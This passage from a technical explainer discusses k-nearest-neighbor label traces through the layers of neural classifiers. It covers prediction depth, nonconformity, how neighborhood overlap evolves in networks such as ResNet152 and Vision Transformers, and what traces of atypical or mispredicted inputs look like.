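| Dog | 6 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 19 |
| Cat | 5 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 34 |
| Fox | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 47 |

Dog has the lowest score and so the best support. Whether 19 is high for an ordinary image depends on k, the number of layers and the network. To judge this, Papernot and McDaniel use a calibration set, which consists of labeled images kept out of training. They compute the nonconformity of each calibration image for its true label. The p-value of a candidate label is the share of calibration images whose score is at least as high as the candidate's.

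The calibration set had 750 images for each of the two digit datasets and 850 for traffic signs. Suppose that, out of 750 images, 90 score at least 19 (the score for dog), 15 score at least 34 (cat) and none reaches 47 (fox). The p-values are then 0.12 for dog, 0.02 for cat and 0 for fox. The method predicts dog, the label with the highest p-value. The prediction's credibility is 0.12, the p-value of dog, and its confidence is 0.98, which is 1 minus the p-value of the runner-up, cat. The confidence is high only because cat has even less support than dog. Credibility is more informative here, since 88 percent of the calibration images have better support for their true label than this image has for dog.

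The sum gives every layer after the input the same weight, so the class with the highest sum can differ from the network's output. Suppose that 8, 8, 8, 6 and 0 of the 10 neighbors at layers 1 to 5 were cats and the rest were dogs. Cat would score 30 and dog 20, so the method would choose "cat" although the network's output was "dog". In Papernot and McDaniel's experiments, overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 99.2 to 99.1 percent on MNIST, from 90.6 to 90.9 on house numbers and from 93.4 to 93.6 on traffic signs.

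Adding over layers also discards their order. If the dog neighbors numbered 5, 5, 5, 6 and 10 at layers 1 to 5, and no layer had more than four cat neighbors, dog would win from layer 1 onward. Its nonconformity would still be 19, but the prediction depth would be 1 instead of 4, so a reader cannot tell from the nonconformity when the agreement arose. For the predicted label, nonconformity is equivalent to the average agreement, since α(ŷ) = kL × (1 − average agreement). In this example, the average over layers 1 to 5 is 0.62, and 50 × 0.38 = 19.

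### How one neighbor can change the depth

Suppose someone corrects the label of one training image from cat to dog, and that image is among the input's neighbors only at layer 3. The vote there changes from 5-4-1 to 4-5-1. Dog now wins at every layer from 2 onward, so the prediction depth falls from 4 to 2. The nonconformity of dog falls only from 19 to 18. If they had relabeled the fox image as dog instead, the vote would be tied at 5-5, and the depth would be 2 or 4 depending on the rule for ties.

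Such a change doesn't require a labeling error. Imagine a large pool of similar images that is 50 percent cats, 40 percent dogs and 10 percent foxes. Ten random draws from it contain more dogs than cats about 30 percent of the time, and equal numbers another 13 percent. With 30 draws, dogs still outnumber cats about a quarter of the time. Under the same assumption of independent draws, the lead of one label over another has a standard error of

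√((s₁ + s₂ − (s₁ − s₂)²) / k),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two labels' shares. For the vote at layer 3 this is 0.30, or three votes out of ten, and the actual lead is one vote.

One remedy is to count a vote as settled only when the leading label is ahead by a minimum number of votes. With a minimum of three, the constructed trace has a depth of 4 both before and after the relabeling, because dog leads by six votes at layer 4. But changing one label can still change the depth when a lead is close to the minimum. With a minimum of five, relabeling one dog as a cat at layer 4 would cut the lead from six votes to four and raise the depth to 5. Requiring a lead can raise the depth but never lower it, so depths computed with different minimums aren't comparable.

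Another remedy is to leave the depth undefined when any of the last three votes is nearly tied, as Murali and colleagues do. For the leading two of several classes, their margin of 0.1 means a lead of less than two votes when k is 10. Layer 3 of the constructed trace is nearly tied by this standard both before and after the relabeling, so the depth is undefined in both cases, which seems fair for a vote this close. However, the last three layers are half of this small trace but only the very end of the 121-layer DenseNet that Murali and colleagues used, where a near-tie at an earlier layer can still shift the depth.

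Dropping the undefined inputs can bias an average. In the DenseNet, Murali and colleagues saw these inputs gradually collect at layer 88 during training, which they attribute to the network needing longer to learn challenging images. If the images left out early in training are the ones that settle late, the average depth of the rest will look too low. A plot of depths should therefore include the number of undefined cases, as theirs does.

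Averaging over networks reduces the variation that comes from training. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks for each combination of architecture and dataset, each time holding out a random tenth of the data. Each image was therefore held out in about 25 networks, and its depth as an unseen image is averaged over those. They found that depth was highly consistent between random starting points. The consistency is in how images compare with one another, and an individual image's depth can still change between networks.

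*Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, Anand and colleagues, 2024) measures how much difficulty scores vary between training runs. Kwok and colleagues trained a small ResNet 40 times on CIFAR-10 and compared several scores, such as an example's average loss during training. When they averaged each score over five runs and then over another five, the median example changed rank by 3 to 10 percent of the dataset, depending on the score, or 1,500 to 5,000 places among the 50,000 training images. Splitting the images into an easier and a harder half put 5 to 20 percent of them in different halves. The main comparison did not include prediction depth, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but they suggest that a ranking from one network needs checking.

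The mean depth across networks also may not match the depth in any one of them. Suppose seven out of ten networks give the constructed cat a depth of 4 and three give it a depth of 2. The mean is 3.4, with a standard error of about 0.3, but no network settled at layer 3. If some of the networks had predicted "cat", their depths would refer to a different answer from the others. It is better to group the networks by prediction before averaging and to show the spread as well as the mean.

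The remedies that apply to a single network compare as follows:

| Measure | Original trace | After relabeling one neighbor at layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction depth | 4 | 2 |
| Depth with a minimum lead of three votes | 4 | 4 |
| Depth, undefined if any of the last three leads is under two votes | undefined | undefined |
| Nonconformity of dog | 19 | 18 |

For a claim about one input in one network, the most sensible choice is a minimum lead together with an undefined category. For a claim about which images are hard for an architecture, averaging over networks matters more. Averaging doesn't require a large k or a large lead, because random errors in single votes partly cancel.

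### Why prediction depth uses the predicted label

If depth were measured against the true label, the constructed cat's depth would be undefined, because the last vote is 10 to 0 for dog. Baldock and colleagues avoided this problem by using the predicted label, which also lets us compute depth for inputs whose true label is unknown.

However, depth does not show whether the answer is right or whether the correct class was readable earlier. If the photograph were of a dog and the votes were the same, the depth would still be 4. Cat wins at layers 0, 1 and 3 of the constructed trace, but the depth would also be 4 if all of those cat neighbors had been foxes. A simple supplement is the last layer at which the true label wins, which is layer 3 here.

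Using the predicted label also means that depth can be computed only after the network has made its prediction. At layer 2 the vote is for dog, and nothing in the trace up to that point shows that it will go back to cat and then return to dog. Stopping the computation early to save time requires a different rule, such as a minimum lead at the current layer.

Baldock and colleagues also considered a definition based on retraining. It would involve leaving an example out of the training set, training networks with different numbers of layers, and recording how many layers a network needs to classify the example correctly. This definition uses the true label and measures what shallower networks can do, rather than what happens partway through a deep one. They point out that it would take a lot of compute and that which of two inputs is harder can depend on the network's depth.

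### Which measure answers which question

Which measure to use depends on the question and on whether the true label is known. When a classifier is in everyday use, the true label usually isn't known, so k-Disagreeing Neighbors and agreement with the true label can't be computed.

| Question | Measure | Needs the true label? | Constructed trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much do the classes overlap around this input in the raw data? | k-Disagreeing Neighbors at layer 0 | Yes | 0.6 |
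| Can a neighbor vote recover the correct class at this layer? | Vote and agreement with the true label | Yes | Yes at layers 0, 1 and 3 |
| How strongly do the neighbors at this layer support the network's answer? | Agreement with the prediction | No | 0.8 at layer 4 |
| How mixed are the neighbors at this layer? | Label entropy | No | 1.36 bits at layer 3 |
| From which layer on does the vote stay with the network's answer? | Prediction depth, with the lead at each layer | No | 4, with a lead of six votes |
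| Is the support for this label unusually weak over all layers? | Nonconformity, compared with a calibration set | Only for the calibration images | 19 for dog |

A study that has room for more than one number per input should publish the full label counts, so that other researchers can compute every measure in the table and apply whatever minimum lead they prefer. Agreement with the prediction is not enough to reconstruct the depth, because a label with a 0.4 share wins a 4-3-3 vote but loses a 5-4-1 vote.

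## What the trace looks like for ordinary inputs

We can judge a single trace only against the usual one for the same network, and the usual one varies a great deal between networks. If only 3 of an image's 30 nearest neighbors have its label at some middle layer, that would be odd in a network trained on handwritten digits, but in a 152-layer network trained on ImageNet it would be at least as good as the average at every layer up to the 142nd.

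### A late jump in a 152-layer network

*Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) gives the most detailed profile of this kind. It tracks neighborhood overlap, the average agreement with the true label. The researchers ran 90,000 ImageNet training images, 300 from each of 300 classes, through ResNet152, a convolutional network with skip connections, and found each image's 30 nearest neighbors among the rest. Neighbors picked at random would give an overlap of 299/89,999, or about 0.003.

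The overlap stays close to zero through most of the network and is only 0.10 at layer 142. It climbs to about 0.7 over the next nine layers and is 0.83 at the output. The table also lists the main groups the images form at each layer.

| Layer | Overlap with the true labels | Main groups of images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | near 0 | Light pictures, dark pictures |
| 34 | near 0 | One single group |
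| 97 | near 0 | Mostly animals, mostly artifacts |
| 142 | 0.10 | The same two, with 97 percent of all images |
| 145 | 0.2 | Smaller groups, such as spiders, cars and dogs |
| 148 | 0.5 | More groups, some with a single class, such as piggy banks |
| 153 (output) | 0.83 | Roughly one group per class |

The same paper also uses "neighborhood overlap" for a different quantity, the share of an image's neighbors at one layer that are also its neighbors at another, whatever their labels. This share, measured against the output layer, is 0.35 at layer 151 and 0.73 at layer 152. So at layer 151, about 21 of an image's 30 neighbors belong to its class, but only 10 or 11 of the 30 are also neighbors at the output. That is still far more than a shared class alone would produce. About 25 of the 299 other images in the class are neighbors at the output, so 21 random members of the class would include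 fewer than two of them on average.

The second measure also shows how much the neighbors change while the agreement curve is flat. Only about a fifth of the neighbors at the input remain after the first layer. From then on, each layer keeps about 95 percent of the previous layer's neighbors, and in the two middle blocks it takes 20 to 30 layers to replace half of them, but at layer 142 almost half change. So for more than a hundred layers, an image's neighbors keep changing, but the new ones also have the wrong label.

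### Why the clusters form so late

The researchers found the groups in the table by estimating how crowded the space around each image was and looking for peaks, which are regions denser than their surroundings. They used the class labels only to describe the groups afterward.

The peaks at the input separate light pictures from dark ones, which doesn't help to classify them. The first 34 layers remove that division, leaving a single mass of images with a few very simple ones at its center, such as dots or blobs on a plain background. These are extreme hubs. One image appears in 75,663 of the 90,000 neighbor lists, while the average is 30. A vote at this layer depends largely on which classes the hubs belong to, so low agreement there doesn't indicate a problem with the input.

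Broad categories then separate before specific ones. Animals separate from artifacts around layer 97, and individual classes separate only after layer 142. The trace uses labels for individual classes, so it doesn't show the earlier separation. If all 30 neighbors of a beagle at layer 97 were animals but none was a beagle, its agreement would be zero. Relabeling the reference images as "animal" and "artifact" would give a different trace for the same network, probably one that rises earlier. When a dataset has many fine classes, a second trace with coarser labels is worth computing before concluding that nothing happens in the middle layers.

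The word "nucleation" in the paper's title comes from physics, where a liquid freezes by forming small crystals that then grow. The comparison is based partly on how the number of same-class neighbors varies across images. At layer 142, a few images already have neighbors of their own class, but most have almost none. At layer 151, almost all the neighbors of many images share their class, while other images still have hardly any matching neighbors. The paper also describes an effective "attractive force" between images of the same class, but this is a metaphor for the result, since the trained network processes each image independently.

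Because of this split, a percentile is more informative than the mean for judging a single image. An image with 21 matching neighbors out of 30 at layer 151 is right at the mean, but it may be less typical than one with 30. To find the percentile, one can measure the agreement of a few thousand images at each layer and see where the new image falls among them. If 8 percent of correctly classified cats have two or fewer matching neighbors at that layer, a cat with two is unusual but not alarming. Where possible, the comparison images should come from the same class, because some classes separate earlier than others.

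How sudden the jump looks depends partly on the measure. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two layers by the similarities between all pairs of images, increases steadily toward the output in the same ResNet152, starting in the early layers. A variant that gives more weight to close pairs shows the jump, and narrowing the variant's range makes the jump sharper. The choice of k also matters. The profile hardly changes over a wide range of k, but the jump is no longer clear at k = 300. Each image has only 299 others in its class, so high agreement at that setting would require nearly the whole class to be among its nearest neighbors. Each image's close neighborhood therefore changes abruptly in the last layers, while the overall arrangement of the images changes more gradually.

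### Other networks and easier images

The 2020 paper reports the same late rise in six networks from two families, ResNet and VGG. In his thesis, Doimo extended the check to ten networks by adding DenseNets and GoogleNet. All ten are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and in all of them agreement increases substantially only near the output. The rise tends to be later and steeper in deeper networks, even when a layer's position is measured as a fraction of the network's total depth.

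In a DenseNet, each layer within a block also receives the outputs of earlier layers through skip connections, and the agreement at these layers goes up and down. The agreement increases steadily when measured only between blocks. A dip inside a dense block is therefore normal for this architecture and is not evidence about the particular input.

The final value also differs, from 0.37 in AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012, to 0.80 in VGG19 and 0.83 in ResNet152. AlexNet's top choice is correct for only 56.5 percent of ImageNet test images, so we would expect its classes to be less well separated. An image that ends with 11 matching neighbors out of 30 would be about average for AlexNet but well below average for ResNet152.

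The images matter as much as the architecture. The 2020 paper compares ResNet152 networks trained on different datasets. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the overlap is already about 0.78 at the input and reaches 1 by layer 34. Digits of the same kind cover much the same pixels, so a neighbor search on raw pixels does well. When the researchers shrank the same digits and moved each one to a random place in the image, the overlap at the input fell to about 0.17. For these altered digits and for CIFAR-10, the overlap increases with depth, but the jump seems to be sharp only for ImageNet. The researchers attribute this to the complexity of the task, since ImageNet has many levels of categories and the other datasets have only ten classes. Having fewer classes also raises chance agreement, so those curves start higher and have less room to rise.

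All these ImageNet profiles come from training images, which may show higher agreement in the last layers than new images do. The baseline for judging a test image's trace should therefore come from other images the network has not seen.

The trace also changes during training, so a baseline from a half-trained network can't be used for the finished one. When Doimo trained a ResNet152 for 90 epochs (passes through the training data), most of the growth in agreement at the output happened in the first 13. After the first epoch, neighbors at the output already matched on animal versus artifact 90 percent of the time.

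### Typical prediction depth in four datasets

Typical prediction depth also varies by dataset. Baldock and colleagues found that, for training images in ResNet18, the mean depth was lowest for Fashion MNIST (small gray pictures of clothes), followed by SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They note that this order matches most people's intuition about which tasks are harder.

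The order of the depths doesn't quite match the order of the network's accuracies, however. ResNet18 classifies 95 percent of SVHN images correctly but 93 percent of Fashion MNIST images, although Fashion MNIST has the lower mean depth. This is probably because depth also reflects how useful the raw pixels are. Clothes in Fashion MNIST are centered on a plain background, so two pairs of trousers already overlap a good deal at the input, whereas the house numbers in SVHN vary in color, lighting and surroundings. The fully connected network in the same study fits this explanation. It has no built-in way to recognize a shape in a new position, and its accuracies follow the same order as the depths, with 90 percent for Fashion MNIST, 85 for SVHN, 59 for CIFAR-10 and 29 for CIFAR-100.

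CIFAR-100 contains the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10 but divides them into ten times as many classes. CIFAR-100's greater depth could be explained by fine distinctions appearing later than coarse ones, as they do in ResNet152. But CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many training images per class, and the networks classify it much less accurately, so the number of classes is not the only possible reason.

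Images that settle late in one network tend to settle late in others. Baldock and colleagues found that the depth at which an image settles correlates more strongly between ResNet18 and VGG16, which are both convolutional, than between VGG16 and the fully connected network. A baseline from a similar architecture therefore gives a reasonable first guess about which images will settle late, but not about the layer at which they will do so.

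### A training change that delays clustering

The profile depends on how the network was trained as well as on its architecture and the images. When Baldock and colleagues changed how they trained a VGG16, its training images formed accurate clusters only in the very last layers.

They wanted to test a link between depth and the output margin, which is the difference between the network's highest and second-highest class scores. Images with a low prediction depth tend to have large margins, so the researchers looked for a form of training that would keep the margins small. The usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a network for raising the score of the correct class even when the answer is already right. They replaced it with a zero-margin hinge loss. For an image with correct class i and class scores z, this is

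loss = Σ_{j≠i} max(0, z_j − z_i).

The loss becomes zero as soon as no other class scores higher than the correct one, so nothing pushes the margin further. (The paper prints the difference the other way round, which would penalize correct answers, but its description fits the order given here.)

They also changed the way the weights are updated. Normally, each update uses a small random batch of images, and the resulting noise appears to favor solutions with larger margins. Full-batch descent uses all the training images for every update, and the researchers combined it with a very small learning rate. This takes a lot of computation, so they used only two CIFAR-10 classes, horse and deer, with 4,096 training images in total. They tried all four combinations:

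| Loss | Updates | Mean accuracy | Mean output margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Random batches | 87.6% | 16 |
| Cross-entropy | Full batch | 86.7% | 11 |
| Zero-margin hinge | Random batches | 83.9% | 0.06 |
| Zero-margin hinge | Full batch | 69.5% | 0.0002 |

Only the last combination delayed the clustering. Through most of that network, the k-NN probes were barely more accurate than in an untrained one.

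These results don't establish that small margins cause late clustering, because the networks also differ in accuracy. With two equally common classes, guessing gives 50 percent, so the last network's accuracy is only about half as far above chance as the first's. Its earlier layers may fail to separate horses from deer because it never learned good features for doing so. The margin explanation also fits the third row poorly, since the margin there is more than 250 times smaller than in the first row, yet the clustering did not shift to the last layers.

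A small margin can't by itself delay the clustering, because dividing the final layer's weights and biases by 1,000 would divide every margin by 1,000 without changing the predictions or any hidden representation. Some other effect of the training must be responsible, and the researchers say that many unknowns may contribute. The experiment does show that a baseline from one VGG16 may be useless for another, even if both were trained on the same images.

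### Agreement with the network, and what memorization does to it

The ImageNet profiles compare neighbors with the true label. *DNN or k-NN* (2018) instead compares the network's predictions with those of a k-NN probe on its last hidden layer, to measure how closely a neighbor vote matches the network. It tests a deep Wide-ResNet, the older convolutional network LeNet and a fully connected network with one hidden layer, each trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

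The probe matched the network more closely as training progressed, and more closely in deeper networks. In the deepest network, the match approached 100 percent on test images by the end of training. Yadav and Chaudhuri obtained a lower figure of 88.1 percent for the last layer, but they used a different network and a single neighbor, which is more likely to be wrong than a vote of 30.

The match alone only weakly supports the researchers' view that networks that generalize well classify by nearest neighbors, because two linear classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine, also matched the network's predictions very closely at the same layer. Once the classes form tight, well-separated clusters, almost any sensible method gives the same answers, so we can't tell from the agreement which method the network resembles.

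The researchers also assigned the training labels at random. A network can learn such labels perfectly, but only by memorizing them, because they have nothing to do with the images. The accuracy of the probes improved gradually from layer to layer when the labels were real, but the probes could recover the memorized random labels of the training images only in the last layers.

ResNet152 has a similar profile on ImageNet, and it generalizes well. A late jump in the agreement of training images is not enough to diagnose memorization, because a hard task with many classes can also produce one.

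Held-out images are a better guide. Besides counting matching predictions, the study compares the probe's vote shares p with the network's class probabilities q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ_c p_c log(p_c / q_c).

The KL divergence of the neighbors' label distribution from the network's output distribution is zero when the two are identical. If all 30 neighbors are cats and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the divergence is 0.11 (with natural logarithms). If half the neighbors are cats and half are dogs, while the network gives "cat" 0.99 and "dog" 0.01, the divergence is 1.61.

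With real labels, the divergence followed the same trend on training and test images throughout training. With random labels, the trends matched only until the network had memorized the training set. After that, the divergence fell almost to zero on the training images, but rose and then leveled off on the test images. We can picture the training images as neatly clustered by their assigned labels, while a new image has neighbors with mixed labels but still gets a confident prediction.

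The researchers also caused ordinary overfitting with real labels by training the Wide-ResNet on part of the data without two common safeguards, random variation of the images and a penalty on large weights. Again the training and test curves separated at about the time the network had memorized its training images, though for CIFAR-100 they began to separate a little earlier, when training accuracy was 90 percent. It therefore makes sense to plot agreement with the prediction separately for training and held-out images. A gap that widens during training is a warning sign of overfitting, and averaging over both sets could hide it.

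### Transformers

Doimo also measured a Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them in 24 blocks. Agreement with the true label rises more gradually than in the convolutional networks. It reaches about 0.4 by block 12, levels off near 0.58 between blocks 15 and 19, and ends at 0.75. A beagle picture with 12 beagles among its 30 nearest neighbors halfway through the network would therefore be typical here, though very unusual in ResNet152.

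Part of the explanation, according to Doimo, is that each block contains an attention step and two fully connected layers, so the picture has already been processed a good deal after a few blocks. The choice of representation may also contribute. He used only the special token from which the network computes its final answer. This token has the same size in every block, whereas a convolutional network's representation changes size dramatically across layers. The token also starts out identical for every image, so a neighbor search on it is meaningless until attention has mixed in information from the patches.

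In Image GPT, the picture generator trained without labels, agreement peaks at 0.35 in layer 20, about as high as at AlexNet's output, and then falls to zero by the end. The model's last layers have to predict pixels, and grouping pictures by class is of little use for that. A loss of agreement in the late layers is therefore normal for such a network.

Published curves for text are not always comparable with these. Nielsen and colleagues looked only at neighbors in the last layer, and the 2025 study of uncertainty in language models tracked the leading answer with a trained lens instead of a neighbor vote. Neither shows what a normal neighbor-label trace looks like in a language model.

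### Three models for tables, three shapes

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, took measurements on models that learn from many tables in advance and can then classify the rows of a new one without further training. The user supplies some labeled rows together with the unlabeled ones. The labeled rows serve as the reference set, and unlike an image classifier, the network receives this set as part of its input.

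For up to 49 datasets, the researchers compared the vote of the five nearest labeled rows with the model's prediction. The three models in the table each have 12 main blocks and classify between 85 and 87 percent of rows correctly on average.

| Model | Raw columns | First block | A later block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 0.817 | 0.885 | 0.902 (eighth) | 0.936 |
| TabPFNv2 | 0.813 | not reported | 0.561 (tenth) | 0.561 |
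| Mitra v1 | not reported | 0.640 | 0.845 (seventh) | 0.777 |

These values are the share of rows where the vote matches the prediction, so they cannot be compared directly with the neighborhood overlaps for ImageNet. Their baseline is also high because many of the datasets have only two classes, and always guessing the most common class would be right for about half of the rows.

In TabICLv2, agreement is high from the start and rises slowly. The largest increase comes between the raw columns and the end of the first block, which includes the step where a separate network condenses each row's columns. Agreement dips slightly twice, from 0.890 to 0.886 at the fourth block and from 0.897 to 0.894 at the sixth. These dips amount to 3 or 4 rows in 1,000, too few to need much explanation. A brief change in a single row's vote in the middle of this network is likewise little basis for a conclusion.

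Mitra's agreement peaks at the seventh block, drops to 0.750 at the tenth and partly recovers. In TabPFNv2, the neighbors match the predictions much less often in the late blocks than in the raw columns. Biloš and colleagues found that TabPFNv2's predictions closely follow a vote of the labeled rows weighted by attention, the network's learned measure of relevance. Rows that get a lot of attention need not be the closest ones by ordinary distance, so the k-NN vote can be wrong even when the model classifies well. In TabPFNv2, it is common for a row's nearest neighbors to support the prediction in the raw columns but not near the output, a pattern that would look suspicious in TabICLv2.

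## What atypical and mispredicted inputs look like

Atypical and mispredicted inputs often have recognizable traces, but no trace occurs only with errors. On average, the labels of their neighbors begin to match the network's prediction at later layers than they do for typical inputs. For some errors, though, the neighbors' labels match the prediction almost from the start, so anyone who doesn't know the true label will mistake these inputs for easy, correctly classified images. Other errors have neighbors of the correct class at first and neighbors of a wrong class in the later layers.

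### Late agreement and the risk of error

Most of the evidence comes from Baldock and colleagues, who trained 250 networks for each combination of three architectures and four datasets. About 25 of each 250 networks trained without a given image, so the researchers could measure how often those networks classified it correctly, and at what depth.

Predictions with a low depth were more likely to be correct and to recur in other networks. To measure agreement between networks, the researchers identified the class that most of them predicted for a held-out image, which they call its consensus class. The share of networks that predict this class is the image's consensus-consistency. If 20 of 25 networks call a picture a frog, its consensus-consistency is 0.8, whether or not the picture shows a frog.

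Plotted against average depth, the consensus-consistency of the images stayed above a falling straight line. In simplified form,

C* ≥ 1 − a·d,

where C* is the consensus-consistency, d is the average depth and a is a positive number that depends on the task. The line is the observed edge of a cloud of points and not a theorem. It means that images that settle early get nearly the same answer from every network. Images that settle late may get the same answer or many different ones.

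The same line explains why, when an image has a low depth, either nearly all the networks classify it correctly or nearly all get it wrong. Let C be the share of networks that classify an image correctly. If the consensus class is the true one, C equals C*, so C is at least 1 − a·d. If the consensus class is wrong, the networks that are right are all outside the consensus, so C is at most 1 − C*, which is at most a·d. For example, if a is 0.05 and an image has a depth of 2, either at least 90 percent of the networks are right about it or at most 10 percent are. At low depth, the networks mostly agree, and their answer is usually correct.

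With only about 25 networks per image, consensus-consistency would be well above zero even if the networks guessed at random. Among ten classes, the most popular would get about five of 25 votes, for a score of 0.2. The researchers acknowledge that using the same networks to find the consensus class and compute the score makes the score slightly too high. In a separate test that avoids part of this problem, they trained 25 ResNet18 networks on the full training set, measured each test image's depth in one of them, and computed consensus-consistency from the other 24. Depth in the one network still predicted how far the others would agree, which is useful to anyone who has only one network.

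Images with low depth also tend to be learned early. Baldock and colleagues recorded the training step after which the network's prediction for an image no longer changed. On average, this step came later for images with higher depth, in all three architectures and all four datasets.

The last relationship concerns margins. Besides the output margin, the researchers looked at the input margin, which is the size of the smallest change to the image that would alter the prediction. They estimated it as

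γ ≈ min over j ≠ i of |z_i − z_j| / ‖∇ₓ(z_i − z_j)‖,

where i is the predicted class and the z's are the class scores. The numerator is the lead over class j, and the denominator is how fast that lead can shrink as the image changes. If the lead is 6 and one unit of change can reduce it by 2, the input margin is about 3.

For VGG16 on the CIFAR-10 test images, depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the logarithm of the output margin and −0.69 with that of the input margin, so depth accounts for about half of the variation in each logarithm across images. These figures use depths and margins averaged over 25 networks, and the depth from a single network would probably correlate less strongly.

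### Four types of example

An image can have one depth when the network trained on it and quite another when it was held out. Baldock and colleagues used the two depths to separate images that are hard for different reasons. The table gives the four extremes, with the images of birds that came closest to each in ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. (The researchers did not pick the birds by hand.)

| Type | Depth when held out | Depth when trained on | Typical trace when held out | Birds |
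|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Low | Low | The correct class wins at every layer, with a growing share | Small garden birds |
| Looks like a different class | Low | High | A wrong class wins at every layer, with a growing share | Birds in flight against a blue background |
| Ambiguous unless the label is given | High | Low | The correct class leads at first, then a wrong one overtakes it | Ostriches |
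| Ambiguous | High | High | No class has much support at first, and the consensus class gains a moderate lead later | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

A photo of a bird against a blue sky resembles a photo of an airplane. When it is held out of training, its neighbors are airplanes from the early layers on, and the network classifies it as an airplane. When the network trains on it with the label "bird", the final layers learn to place it among the birds, but the early layers still place it among the airplanes, so the vote switches late and the training depth is high.

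Ostriches show the reverse. The early layers place them among other birds with moderate support. The later layers keep an ostrich there if it is in the training set, but tend to move it to another class if it isn't. This may be because the later layers rely on features that most birds share and ostriches lack, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The two ambiguous types had much lower consensus-consistency than the other two. For the fully ambiguous images, the final class is correct in a sizable share of cases, so a weak, late trace doesn't mean the answer is wrong.

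These descriptions are based on averages over the 100 images nearest to each extreme, and most images lie between the extremes. Averaging can also hide the shape of individual traces. If each of 100 images switched abruptly from "bird" to "deer", but at different layers, the average would show a gradual decline in support for "bird".

The training depth is unavailable for an input without a known label, and the held-out depth alone can't distinguish the garden bird from the bird that looks like an airplane. The vote shares may help with images that settle late. A class that leads in the early layers and then loses its lead suggests a case like the ostrich, while scattered early votes suggest an unclear picture or a rare kind of bird.

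### Errors that the neighbors support from the start

The truck without a cab that Meng and colleagues describe is an error of this kind. They found it with a VGG16 that has 89.93 percent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images. They had three difficulty scores for each image: how mixed its neighbors are in the raw pixels, its prediction depth, and how far 51 people disagreed with the recorded label. The truck scored low on all three, so even combining the scores would not have singled it out.

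The same group of images contained two ships that the network also misclassified. One had a red stripe along its hull, and red patterns are more common on trucks. The other had a green deck and lay on green water, and green often goes with frogs. Meng and colleagues suggest that the colors caused the errors. If so, the neighbors couldn't have exposed the errors, because they resembled the ships in color.

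A wrong label in the dataset produces the same trace, except that the network's prediction is correct. Papernot and McDaniel found their mislabeled test digits this way. Their search turned up doubtful cases as well as clear mistakes. One handwritten digit was probably a 5 that the writer had corrected to a 0. Two photographs of house numbers were labeled with a digit cut off at the left edge instead of the digit in the center. The search found no wrong labels among the traffic signs.

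When the neighbors at every layer contradict the recorded label, either the network or the label may be wrong. A picture labeled "bird" with airplane neighbors could be a mislabeled airplane or a real bird in a blue sky. The label counts could be identical in both cases, so someone has to look at the picture.

### Correct at an inner layer, wrong at the output

*Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compares two handwritten digits from MNIST, a 9 that the network misclassified and an 8 that it classified correctly. At one hidden layer the 9's nearest neighbors were all nines, and at the next they were a mix of nines and fives. The 8 had only eights as neighbors at both layers. The 9 was twice as far from its neighbors as the 8 was from its own at the earlier layer, and five times as far at the later one. At the earlier layer the labels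 were unanimous for both digits, so only the distances showed that the 9 was unusual. One pair of digits isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but it is a good reason to store distances along with labels.

In principle, the vote from an earlier layer could correct such errors. Baldock and colleagues tried this on the 100 held-out images that came closest to "ambiguous unless the label is given". The full ResNet18 classified 25 percent of them correctly, while the neighbor vote at layer 4 was correct for 98 percent.

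Much of this improvement follows from how the researchers chose the images, which had a low training depth and a high held-out depth. A low training depth means that, in a network trained on the image, the neighbors vote for its label from an early layer on. The early layers of a network that never saw the image should process it similarly, so the early vote will usually be correct there too. A high held-out depth means that the vote changes at a late layer before it settles on the final answer. If the vote starts with the correct class and then changes, the final answer is likely to be wrong. The researchers therefore selected images for which the early vote tends to be right and the output tends to be wrong.

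This selection also requires the true labels, because measuring an image's depth when it is trained on with its correct label requires knowing that label. The result shows that the early layers can contain usable information about the correct class when the output is wrong, but it doesn't provide a rule for correcting new images. Even a perfect rule for these images would have a small effect, because they make up 0.2 percent of the 50,000. Correcting 73 of them would raise overall accuracy by about 0.15 percentage points.

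Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, measured how common such errors are over a whole test set, using small trained classifiers instead of neighbor votes. They attached six of these internal classifiers to each network, after about 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 percent of its computation, and could train them without changing the original network. The network in the table is a VGG16 that classifies 59 percent of test images correctly on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

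| First correct answer | Share of test images | Share that is wrong at the output |
|---|---|---|
| After 15% of the computation | 24% | 3% |
| After 30% | 15% | 4% |
| After 45% | 14% | 3% |
| After 60% | 6% | 2% |
| After 75% | 8% | 3% |
| After 90% | 4% | 1% |
| At the output | 4% | 0% |
| Never | 25% | 25% |

Both columns are percentages of all test images. The network misclassifies 41 percent of the images. At least one internal classifier was right for 39 percent of these errors, or 16 percent of all images. In some of Kaya and colleagues' other networks, the share of errors reached about 50 percent. They call this destructive overthinking, by analogy with people who talk themselves out of a correct answer.

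Each image has six chances to be right, so the count includes some lucky guesses. If each of the six internal classifiers chose at random between the correct class and one other plausible class, at least one would be right 98 percent of the time, even though no layer reliably favored the correct class. The researchers also found 46 images that only the first internal classifier got right. Random guessing would produce about 13 such cases, and guessing among plausible classes would produce more.

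The later layers also correct far more answers than they make wrong. The first internal classifier is right on about 24 percent of the images, and the output is right on about 59 percent. Both are right on about 21 percent, so the later layers correct the first classifier's answer on about 38 percent of the images and lose a correct answer on about 3 percent. Replacing the output with the first classifier's answer would lower accuracy from about 59 percent to 24 percent.

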